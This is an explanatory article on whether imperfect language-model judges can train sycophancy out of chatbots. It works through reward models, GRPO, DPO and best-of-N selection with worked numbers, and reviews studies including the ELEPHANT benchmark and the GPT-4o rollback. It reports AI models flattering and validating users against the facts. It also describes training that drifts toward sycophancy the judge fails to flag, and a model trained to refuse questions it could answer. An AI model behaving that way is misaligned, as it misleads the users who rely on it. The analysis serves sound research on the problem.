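# Can models that cannot recognize sycophancy be used to train it away?

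## Support, validation, and how models are graded in training

In artificial intelligence research, sycophancy means agreeing with users, praising them or taking their side more than the facts or merits warrant. The word usually describes large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to continue text from enormous amounts of writing, and are then trained further in how to answer people. The Greek *sukophantēs* joins "fig" and "reveal", and Athenians came to use it for people who made false accusations for personal gain, according to *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). Language model researchers mostly use the word for a pattern of flattery in the replies, whatever produces it, without implying that the model is scheming.

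Developers now often train a language model using grades that another model gives its replies. To reduce sycophancy this way, they need a grader that can distinguish between replies that can look very similar. Suppose a user writes: "I promised my sister I'd watch her kids on Saturday, then cancelled an hour before because a friend had a spare concert ticket. She missed a shift at work and now she won't answer my calls. I feel awful. But she's overreacting, right?"

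A supportive reply might read: "It's painful when your sister won't pick up. But she lost a day's pay because you cancelled at the last minute for a concert, and I don't think she's overreacting. I'd apologize without bringing up the ticket and offer to cover the pay she lost."

An example of a validating reply is "It's painful when your sister won't pick up. You did nothing wrong by cancelling, and she shouldn't shut you out over one Saturday. Give her time to calm down."

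And a cold one: "No. You broke a promise and it cost her money. Apologize."

A supportive reply acknowledges the user's feelings and situation but judges their claims and conduct independently, whereas a validating reply endorses the user's view or conduct whatever its merits. The supportive and validating replies open with the same sentence, and the supportive and cold replies reach the same verdict. A grader that judges by warmth, or merely rewards disagreement, will therefore sort them wrongly. The usual worry about cures for sycophancy is that they make models cold. A model that becomes cold, contrary or dismissive after being trained or told to avoid flattery has over-corrected.

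The message contains a feeling (awful), a claim (she's overreacting) and an action (cancelling). A reply can acknowledge the feeling without taking a position on the claim or the action, which have to be judged on the circumstances. "You did nothing wrong by cancelling" would be true, and kind, if the user had cancelled because an ambulance was taking them to hospital. A grader therefore can't identify sycophancy from a list of suspect phrases. It has to weigh the circumstances, and it has only the user's account of them.

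Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn this into a rule with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a stated belief or a question that invites agreement. The reply moves toward that cue. Moving toward it makes the reply less honest or rigorous, for instance by omitting a correction or leaving a premise unexamined. "She's overreacting, right?" is a cue, and the validating reply moves toward it and omits the lost shift. The supportive reply also moves toward the user, in its first sentence, but without becoming less honest or rigorous.

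In one of their examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and that a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. One reply names strengths and suggests checking whether the introduction motivates the problem. Another agrees that the advisor is too cautious and advises against much revision. Li and colleagues count only the second reply as sycophantic. The introduction might in fact be ready, but the reply would still be sycophantic because it expresses certainty without grounds. Some researchers would rather make factual error the test. That gives a cleaner measure, but it helps little in the sister's case, where no fact settles who is right.

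### What researchers count as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers published from 2023 to 2026 and sorted the behaviors in them by what the reply favors and how openly it does so. The table shows how many papers cover each combination; one paper may cover several.

| What the reply favors | Openly | Through framing, omission or tone |
|---|---|---|
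| A checkable claim | 44 | 11 |
| An opinion or preference | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's emotions | 11 | 5 |

Most research on sycophancy covers questions with a known correct answer, where a model answers correctly and then abandons its answer when the user objects. The validating reply to the concert-goer is a different kind of sycophancy. It supports an opinion both openly and by omission, since it never mentions the lost shift. A model that sticks to its correct answers in arithmetic may still be sycophantic in cases like this.

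Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed less on what it is. Abandoning a correct position after pushback scored highest, at 2.13. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, affirming feelings as valid whether or not that is appropriate scored 1.40, and shifting to match the user's stance on an interpersonal conflict scored 1.34. Omitting feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39, with ratings spread widely, and deferential language scored 0.21. Mirroring the user's writing style scored slightly below zero.

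Overall, the experts recognized deference to a user's *position* even when it was subtle, but they recognized deference to the user as a *person* mainly when it was blatant. This contrast is suggestive at best, because it lost statistical significance in one of two alternative codings of the ratings. The ratings were very stable when averaged over all 106 experts (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but a single expert's ratings were not (0.18). This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to build a grader, because a judge of these behaviors checked against one or two annotators would be held to a standard that changes with the choice of annotator.

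Company rules have moved toward distinguishing feelings from claims. In the passages Ye and colleagues collected, OpenAI's early guidance was about the assistant changing its stance to please the user. In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage on mental health under which the assistant should affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress.

### Face, and the ELEPHANT benchmark

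A benchmark is a standard test that researchers run on many models. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built one for cases like the quarrel with the sister. They start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect positive face by affirming the user, and negative face by avoiding anything that would challenge or impose on them. Social sycophancy, in their account, is doing too much of either. They measure four dimensions:

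- Validation: the reply affirms the user's emotions and perspective, as in "you're right to feel this way".
- Indirectness: the reply hedges where clear guidance is due. The concert-goer might read that family situations are complicated and only they can decide.
- Framing: the reply accepts the user's description of the problem. "Give her time to calm down" takes for granted that the sister's temper is what needs fixing.
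- Moral sycophancy: the model backs whichever side is asking. If the sister wrote in with her version, it would assure her too that she had done nothing wrong.

For the first three dimensions, a language model labels whether each reply shows the behavior, and the score is the tested model's rate minus the rate in human replies to the same prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and left the user's framing unchallenged in 88%, compared with 60%. For the moral dimension, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model retell each from the wrongdoer's side. When asked for only a verdict, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts on average.

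Those numbers need careful interpretation, because the opening sentence of the supportive reply could count as validation, and a forum crowd that validates in 22% of cases is a poor standard for how a supportive friend should respond. Cheng and colleagues grant that the right amount of affirmation depends on context. The moral test is harder to dismiss. A model that consistently judged that neither party did wrong would produce the same pattern, but the pairs come from conflicts in which the crowd had sided with one party.

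Newer models still have this problem. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran ELEPHANT's Reddit-based tests on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the consumer apps, the share of sycophantic results across all four dimensions ranged from 57.4% for Gemini to 81.6% for ChatGPT. These figures do not subtract the human rate. Through the APIs that researchers normally use, three of the four models scored lower and DeepSeek scored higher. Klem and Peters warn that some of these measures may count appropriate empathy as sycophancy. None of the earlier measures that Batzner and colleagues reviewed assessed how people perceive the replies.

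### How grades become behavior

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, samples one, and repeats. Together, these steps give every possible reply a probability. Researchers call the model in training the policy when they think of it as this distribution over replies. Training changes the probabilities, which before training might be 50% for something like the validating reply to the concert-goer, 30% for the supportive one and 20% for the cold one (these numbers are invented).

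Traditionally, grading starts with human annotators, who read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each choice produces a preference pair, with one reply marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training needs far more grades than people can supply, so developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to these pairs. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number as the score. In the usual setup, the difference *d* between two scores gives the probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring reply, by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Any feature that predicts being chosen therefore raises a reply's score, including taking the user's side if annotators tend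 to prefer replies that do.

In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The update uses only the ratings, so it doesn't include any reasons an annotator had.

Unlike a reward model, a judge gets its standard from instructions in words. It is a language model that is told, for example, to decide whether a reply takes the user's side without grounds, and it returns a score or a label. Judges cost little and can replace annotators or the reward model. Developers also hope that a model may be better at telling good replies from bad ones than at producing good ones, a difference known as the generation–discrimination gap. If the gap exists for sycophancy, a model that flatters users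 could still be a decent judge of flattery.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to limit how far the policy drifts. Cheng and colleagues made such pairs from their judge's labels, matching a model reply labeled affirming with one that was not. They marked the non-affirming reply as chosen where people had not affirmed the user, and the affirming reply as chosen where people had. A mislabeled reply in such a set trains the policy in the wrong direction.

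Best-of-N selection requires no training. The model writes N replies, a grader scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. With the invented shares above and N = 4, if the grader always ranks validating replies first, the user gets one 94% of the time, since only one batch in sixteen contains none. If the grader always ranks supportive replies first, the user gets one 76% of the time, up from 30%. Selection amplifies the grader's preference in both cases. Developers can also use the selected replies as training examples, which builds that preference into the policy.

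### Measuring a judge

Suppose people have sorted 100 replies into sycophantic and not, and a judge then goes through the same replies.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it sycophantic | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| People call it not sycophantic | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The judge's hit rate, the share of sycophantic replies it flags, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its false alarm rate, the share of the other replies it wrongly flags, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. It agrees with people on 84 of the 100 replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 80.

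Kappa corrects for this. People call 20% of the replies sycophantic and the judge flags 20%, so even if their labels were unrelated, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of cases. The judge beats that by 16 points out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, which is what the judge that never flags scores. The correction can be large in practice. When two of the survey's researchers sorted the 70 papers into the cells of their taxonomy, they agreed on 88.3% of the decisions, but kappa was only 0.652, because most papers fall outside most cells and two coders will often both answer "no". Li and colleagues used a related measure for three annotators who applied their rule to 48 items, and got 0.72 on whether a reply had lost rigor but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue.

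These figures don't show what kind of reply the judge gets wrong, and two judges with identical tables can differ completely in this respect. If the 8 sycophantic replies it missed have nothing in common, its errors will tend to average out over many thousands of grades. But if all 8 are warm and well written, the error is systematic, meaning it recurs on the same kind of reply, and training would push the policy toward warm, well-written sycophancy.

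### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

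In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on May 2, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This early assessment did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

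Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the updated model. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update.

The thumbs ratings came from people, so the episode is not evidence about model judges. But it showed developers that users' approval was a poor guard against sycophancy, and the easiest substitute, a language model, may have the same fault. There are three possible answers to whether a model that cannot recognize sycophancy can be used to train it away. One is that such a grader will fail, because it cannot reward a difference it does not detect and may reward the more sycophantic reply. Another is that an imperfect grader is enough, provided it prefers the less sycophantic reply more often than not and its errors are not concentrated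 on one kind of reply. The third is that developers may be able to construct the training data or objective so that no person or model has to recognize sycophancy in a reply.

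## The case that a judge blind to sycophancy cannot remove it

Suppose a company trains its chatbot with a reward model, finds that the chatbot flatters users, and adds a judge that deducts points from every reply it flags as sycophantic. There is a simple argument that this penalty will fail if the judge cannot tell support from validation. The argument rests on three premises, all open to objection.

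One premise is that training changes only what the grade distinguishes. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, and training makes each reply more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. If the supportive reply and the validating reply to the concert-goer earn equal rewards, training does not shift the model from one to the other. The objection is that training can also pass on traits that nobody graded. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models became sycophantic after DPO on seemingly neutral preference pairs when the chosen replies came from a sycophantic model, but not when they came from a non-sycophantic one. A blind judge might therefore reduce sycophancy by accident,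 if the replies it chose came from a less sycophantic model.

The argument also assumes that a judge which cannot separate support from validation penalizes both equally. A judge that relies on warmth would, and Li and colleagues argue that better detectors won't solve the problem until someone defines the boundary between the two. The objection is that few judges are completely blind. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a sycophancy judge agreed with human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with one another, though the test used questions about images rather than family quarrels.

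The remaining premise is that other parts of the reward favor agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, showed how this can happen unintentionally. They had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 steps of GRPO with judges that followed such instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500.

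The effect is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. The researchers also raise the main objection to the premise, which is that in three sets of human preference data, people's preference for validating replies was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

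If all three premises hold, the judge does not affect the balance between support and validation, and the rest of the reward pushes the model toward validation.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when a reward has this effect. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually given through a reward model. They considered prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it endorsed that belief.

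Developers usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or base policy. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β lets the policy move further from the base policy to increase the reward.

This trade-off has an exact solution. For a given prompt, each reply ends up with

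new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's replies and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized form, training creates no new replies and only reweights those the base model could already write.

Let *A* be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. It follows from the reweighting that

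change in the share of agreeing replies = Cov(*A*, e^(β × reward)) / *Z*

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so sycophancy grows exactly when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights, whatever the reason. A reward model that favors cheerful replies will increase sycophancy if agreeing replies are more cheerful. This makes the claim that training changes only what the grade distinguishes more precise. Training changes sycophancy if the grade correlates with it among the replies the model actually writes, even if the grader has no concept of sycophancy. However, the formula treats each prompt separately, while training a real model on one prompt can change its replies to others, so the formula does not rule out the accidental transfer seen with neutral data.

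When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change is approximately

β × share agreeing × share correcting × (mean reward of agreeing replies − mean reward of correcting replies)

Under weak pressure, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher mean reward. Its size also depends on the product of the two groups' shares. If the base model almost never agrees with false beliefs, that product is close to zero, so even a biased reward has little effect.

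When training pressure is strong, the average reward for a type of reply may not predict whether training favors it. Suppose every agreeing reply earns 1 point, while one in ten correcting replies is brilliant and earns 5, and the rest earn 0. Correcting replies average only 0.5, so light training with β = 0.1 favors agreement. At β = 2, each brilliant correction has a weight of e^10, about 22,000, compared with about 7 for an agreeing reply, so nearly all the probability goes to the brilliant corrections. Conversely, if a reward favors correction on average, a few flattering replies with extremely high rewards could make strong training favor flattery.

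Best-of-N selection behaves similarly. The change in the share of agreeing replies is *N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N*−1)), where *U* is the fraction of the base policy's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. Agreement grows if agreeing replies tend to rank near the top, and a larger *N* gives more weight to the highest ranks. Selection depends only on rank, so a flattering reply that outscores all the others by 0.01 is as certain to be selected as one that outscores them by 5.

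### A blind judge in numbers

In a made-up example, half of the base model's replies to a prompt are sycophantic. Before a judge is added, the reward is 0.5 for these replies and 0 for the others, and β is 2. Each sycophantic reply then has a weight of e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, and each of the others has a weight of 1. After training, the sycophantic share is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or about 73%, a rise of 23 percentage points. The approximation for small β predicts a rise of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points.

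If we add a judge that deducts one point from every reply it flags, and it flags 60% of the sycophantic replies and 60% of the others, both groups lose 0.6 points on average and the gap between them is still 0.5. This judge is blind in the relevant sense because its hit rate equals its false alarm rate. The exact formula also shows that the judge has no effect. A flag multiplies a reply's weight by e^(−2), about 0.14, so the average weight in each group shrinks to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.14, or about 48% of what it was. Because the shrinkage is the same in both groups, it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and sycophancy still rises from 50% to about 73%. A deduction of ten points per flag would cancel in the same way.

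Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a related result for GRPO with a grader that makes mistakes. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on how often the grader accepts good replies minus how often it accepts bad ones. For a judge of sycophancy, this difference equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. When it is positive, the policy improves, and the case for imperfect judges builds on this result. When it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and when it is negative, bad replies come to dominate. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a small Qwen model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted grades.

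In their model, the faulty grade is the whole reward, so a blind grader has no effect on sycophancy. In the example here, the rest of the reward favors sycophancy, so training with a blind judge increases it. A judge that flagged sycophantic replies less often than others would increase it further. If it flagged 40% of the sycophantic replies and 60% of the others, sycophancy would reach 79%.

A judge may also be blind to the difference between support and validation while reacting to something else. Take the three replies to the concert-goer, with the base shares of 50% validating, 30% supportive and 20% cold, the same advantage of 0.5 for the validating reply, and β = 2. Compare training without a judge with training on a judge that deducts one point for warmth:

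| | Base model | No judge | Judge penalizes warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating | 50% | 73% | 43% |
| Supportive | 30% | 16% | 10% |
| Cold | 20% | 11% | 47% |

Here the judge reduces sycophancy, contrary to the argument's conclusion, but it does so by making the model cold. The model gives fewer supportive replies than it did without the judge. If a test counted only validating replies, the training would look successful.

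### How a bias in comparisons becomes a bias in the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's preference for agreement to the comparisons it was trained on. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting reply matter here, because a choice between two agreeing replies is not evidence of a preference between agreement and correction.

For each such pair, let *p* be the probability that annotators choose the agreeing reply. The log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), are 0 when *p* is 50% and positive when it is higher. Shapira and colleagues define the annotators' bias as the average of these log-odds. If the annotators' choices fit the reward model's formula, this average equals the gap between the two groups' mean rewards. In the simplest case, a gap of 0.5 means that annotators choose the agreeing reply about 62% of the time. Training amplifies this preference. If half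 of the base model's replies are sycophantic, training raises that share to 73% at β = 2 and 92% at β = 5.

Agreeing replies can win most comparisons against corrections and still earn a lower mean reward, because rare but lopsided losses count heavily. Suppose 95% of agreeing replies each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so outrageous that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing replies then win 57% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so their mean reward is slightly lower than that of corrections.

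Real choices rarely fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues give an example with inconsistent preferences in which the annotators' bias is positive, at 0.316, but the fitted reward slightly favors correction. They also prove a limit on how far the reward gap can fall below the bias. If the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by ε on average for these pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the gap is at least the bias minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With a bias of 0.5, an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the gap is still at least about 0.28.

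Annotators might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is therefore stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. ChatGPT users do this when they give replies a thumbs up or down, and OpenAI suspected that these ratings contributed to the GPT-4o episode.

The derivation also holds when a language model makes the comparisons. If the judge picks at random between replies that agree with the user and replies that correct the user, the log-odds of its choices are zero, so a reward built only from those choices would leave sycophancy unchanged under weak optimization pressure. If the judge leans toward agreement, the reward would too, as it would with a human judge.

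### Tests on public reward models

To see how often real rewards favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues added pressure from the user to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. In others, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 128 replies, half under instructions to support the user's view and half to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

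The agreeing replies had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, so size did not help. These reward models favored correction on most prompts, which counts against the claim that rewards favor sycophancy in general. But training on such a reward would still push the model toward sycophancy on about a third of the questions.

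Shapira and colleagues then sorted the prompts by whether the reward model favored agreement or correction, and ran best-of-N selection on replies from a separate model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the replies, which makes this result less surprising. Still, it shows that a preference measured on replies written under instruction carried over to replies that another model wrote without such instruction. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

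The 30–40% figure could be too high. The instructions to agree may have produced a more encouraging style, which reward models may score highly whether or not the response agrees with the user, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also had no mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. The figure could also be too low, because factual questions have correct answers that a reward model can score highly. The quarrel with the sister has no correct answer, so agreement might well score better there.

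### When the judge shares the policy's blind spots

A company may well use a judge from the same family as the model it is training, or one trained on much of the same data. If that shared training led the model to favor validating replies to the concert-goer, the judge will probably favor them too. The judge could then be good at detecting other models' flattery and still miss the kind this model produces.

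*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges also miss factual errors, marking wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves. As a result, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. Models also judge less well when they could not have written the better reply. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared pairs of replies from a smaller one, only one of which had been improved using user feedback. It preferred the improved reply 87.7% of the time on requests where it could make the improvement unaided, but only 72.2% on requests where it could not.

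Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because they are often wrong on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompting styles each, pick the better of two replies. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. At that correlation, ten judges carry only as much information about the average error rate as about 3.5 independent judges. The formula is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

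Using better judges, or judges from competing companies, does not solve this. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right on 91–93% of pairs from a standard benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a harder set of safety comparisons, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. The leading models' errors were barely correlated with those of the small open models (about 0.07), but adding the small models to the panel did no better than a majority vote of the three leading models on the standard benchmark.

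Judges also tend to favor replies from models like themselves. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families compare replies from all four. They held the replies fixed and changed the judge, so that a family that writes better replies would not look biased for preferring them. On average, a reply got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in its own family than from judges in other families, and the gap ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across families. Controlling for human quality ratings did not weaken the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, and hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

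In GRPO and best-of-N selection, all the competing replies come from the same policy, so a judge's preference for its own model family has no effect if it favors them all equally. It cancels out, just as a blind judge's penalty does. It would cause trouble in preference pairs that mix replies from different models, or if the judge favored some of the policy's replies more than others. The second problem is plausible, because Awuni and colleagues found that their measure of family preference shrank by 61% once they accounted for how predictable each text was to the judge. If the policy writes validating replies most often, a related judge may find them the most predictable and favor them for that reason. Errors that the judge shares with the policy are a greater worry, because they can affect the scores of sycophantic replies without affecting those of supportive ones.

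None of these studies of shared errors and self-preference tested sycophancy in particular, but experiments on factual questions show how a judge's recurring error can affect the model it trains. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models in 814 runs to answer short questions or say "I don't know", mostly with language models as judges. In a training set of 750 questions, one strict judge rejected eleven of the model's only twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, the model declined to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, though it had known all the answers before.

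To check that those few verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance set them by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the official answer key, the trained models refused 5% of new questions when all twelve answers passed and 90% when none did. The models also refused to name many capitals that their judges would have accepted. A majority vote of five judges did not help because they shared the same doubt. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall rate of "I don't know" revealed the damage.

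The parallel with sycophancy is imperfect because this judge wrongly rejected good answers, whereas a judge blind to sycophancy would wrongly accept bad ones. In these experiments, accepting a wrong answer to one question rarely affected answers to others. But the form of an answer did spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Siding with the user is more like a form than a single wrong fact, since a model can do it in reply to almost any personal question, so it would probably spread too if a judge rewarded it. Yue and Vance did not test open-ended replies, and in their one attempt with a different task, about when to refuse requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories.

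## The case that an imperfect judge is enough

A typical judge catches some sycophancy, misses the rest, and flags some good replies by mistake. The optimistic view is that developers can train with such a judge anyway. Training uses many thousands of grades, and each one changes the model only slightly, so the judge's mistakes should largely cancel out while its correct grades add up. If so, the judge only needs to be better than chance.

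How much better follows from a short derivation. Let *h* be the judge's hit rate, *f* its false alarm rate, and λ the number of points it deducts per flag. Sycophantic replies then lose λ*h* points on average and the others lose λ*f*, so the judge opens a gap of λ(*h* − *f*) between them. The rest of the reward may already favor sycophantic replies, by 0.5 points in the earlier example. Under weak training pressure only the mean rewards matter, as Shapira and colleagues showed, so sycophancy falls if

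λ(*h* − *f*) > the reward's existing advantage for sycophantic replies

If a judge flags 60% of sycophantic replies and 30% of the others, and half of all replies are sycophantic, it is wrong about 35% of replies. But with λ = 3, sycophantic replies are penalized 0.9 points more on average than the others, which exceeds the 0.5 needed. Any λ above about 1.7 would be enough. Developers choose λ, so in principle they can raise it to make up for an even weaker judge. One that flags 52% of sycophantic replies and 48% of the others would need a λ above 12.5.

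Rad and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for their theoretical model, in which the grade is the whole reward. If nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point, any grader that is better than chance brings it to the same final accuracy as a perfect grader, and mistakes only slow training. Their experiments match this conclusion less closely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, lists the scores from these experiments for a grader whose acceptance rates for good and bad answers differed by 0.3, as in the example. The trained model scored 16.0 on coding problems when the grader mostly erred by rejecting good answers and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting bad ones, compared with 20.8 under clean grades.

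### When the same kinds of reply always escape

The argument from averaging treats each flag as a fresh toss of a weighted coin. Suppose the judge really works like that, so that it flags any given sycophantic reply on 60% of calls and any other reply on 30%. Over many calls, a sycophantic reply earns 0.5 − 3 × 0.6 = −1.3 on average, and another reply earns −3 × 0.3 = −0.9. With β = 2 and half of the base model's replies sycophantic, the exact formula gives

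e^(2 × −1.3) / (e^(2 × −1.3) + e^(2 × −0.9)) = 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.165) = 31%

Sycophancy falls from 50% to 31%, whereas without a judge it would have risen to 73%.

A second judge could have the same two rates but give the same reply the same verdict every time. It would flag all the gushing sycophancy, which makes up 60% of the sycophantic replies, and none of the calm, well-argued 40%. It would also flag a fixed 30% of the other replies.

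| Kind of reply | Share before | Reward | Weight e^(2 × reward) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, always flagged | 30% | −2.5 | 0.007 | 0.2% |
| Sycophantic, never flagged | 20% | 0.5 | 2.718 | 60.7% |
| Other, always flagged | 15% | −3 | 0.002 | under 0.1% |
| Other, never flagged | 35% | 0 | 1 | 39.1% |

Sycophancy rises to about 61%, because training moves the model toward sycophantic replies that the judge doesn't flag. This is better than training with no judge, but worse than not training at all. The judge flagged 45% of replies before training and flags 0.3% afterwards, so a developer who watched the flag rate would think the problem was nearly solved. But the judge's hit rate has fallen from 60% to under 1%, although the judge has not changed.

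A larger penalty doesn't help, because it doesn't apply to the replies that the judge passes. Even with an unlimited penalty, sycophancy would end at about 61%. To bring sycophancy below 50% with the same false alarm rate, this kind of judge would need a hit rate above 74%.

The two judges are almost interchangeable under light training and drift apart as the pressure grows:

| β | No judge | Errors vary from call to call | Same kinds always escape |
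|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| 1 | 62% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 31% | 61% |
| 5 | 92% | 12% | 87% |

The type of error therefore matters as much as the error rate, and a short trial run may not show which type a judge makes. The formula somewhat overstates the harm, though, because it assumes that training can raise the probability of each reply separately. A real model learns general habits, so it cannot easily exploit sycophantic replies that the judge misses if those replies have nothing in common.

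### Random and recurring errors in experiments

Experiments with random grading errors mostly support this view. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers to a problem. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within a point of the 89% reached with clean grades, and with 30% it stayed within about two points. At 40% it dropped substantially. Reversing a group's results exactly reverses the update, so at 20% there are four updates in the right direction for each one in the wrong direction.

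Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy started at 49% and peaked at 90% with the real tests, 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. So even the small judge improved the policy substantially. But they drew the reversals anew each time a problem came up, and they note that this does not model a judge's persistent blind spots.

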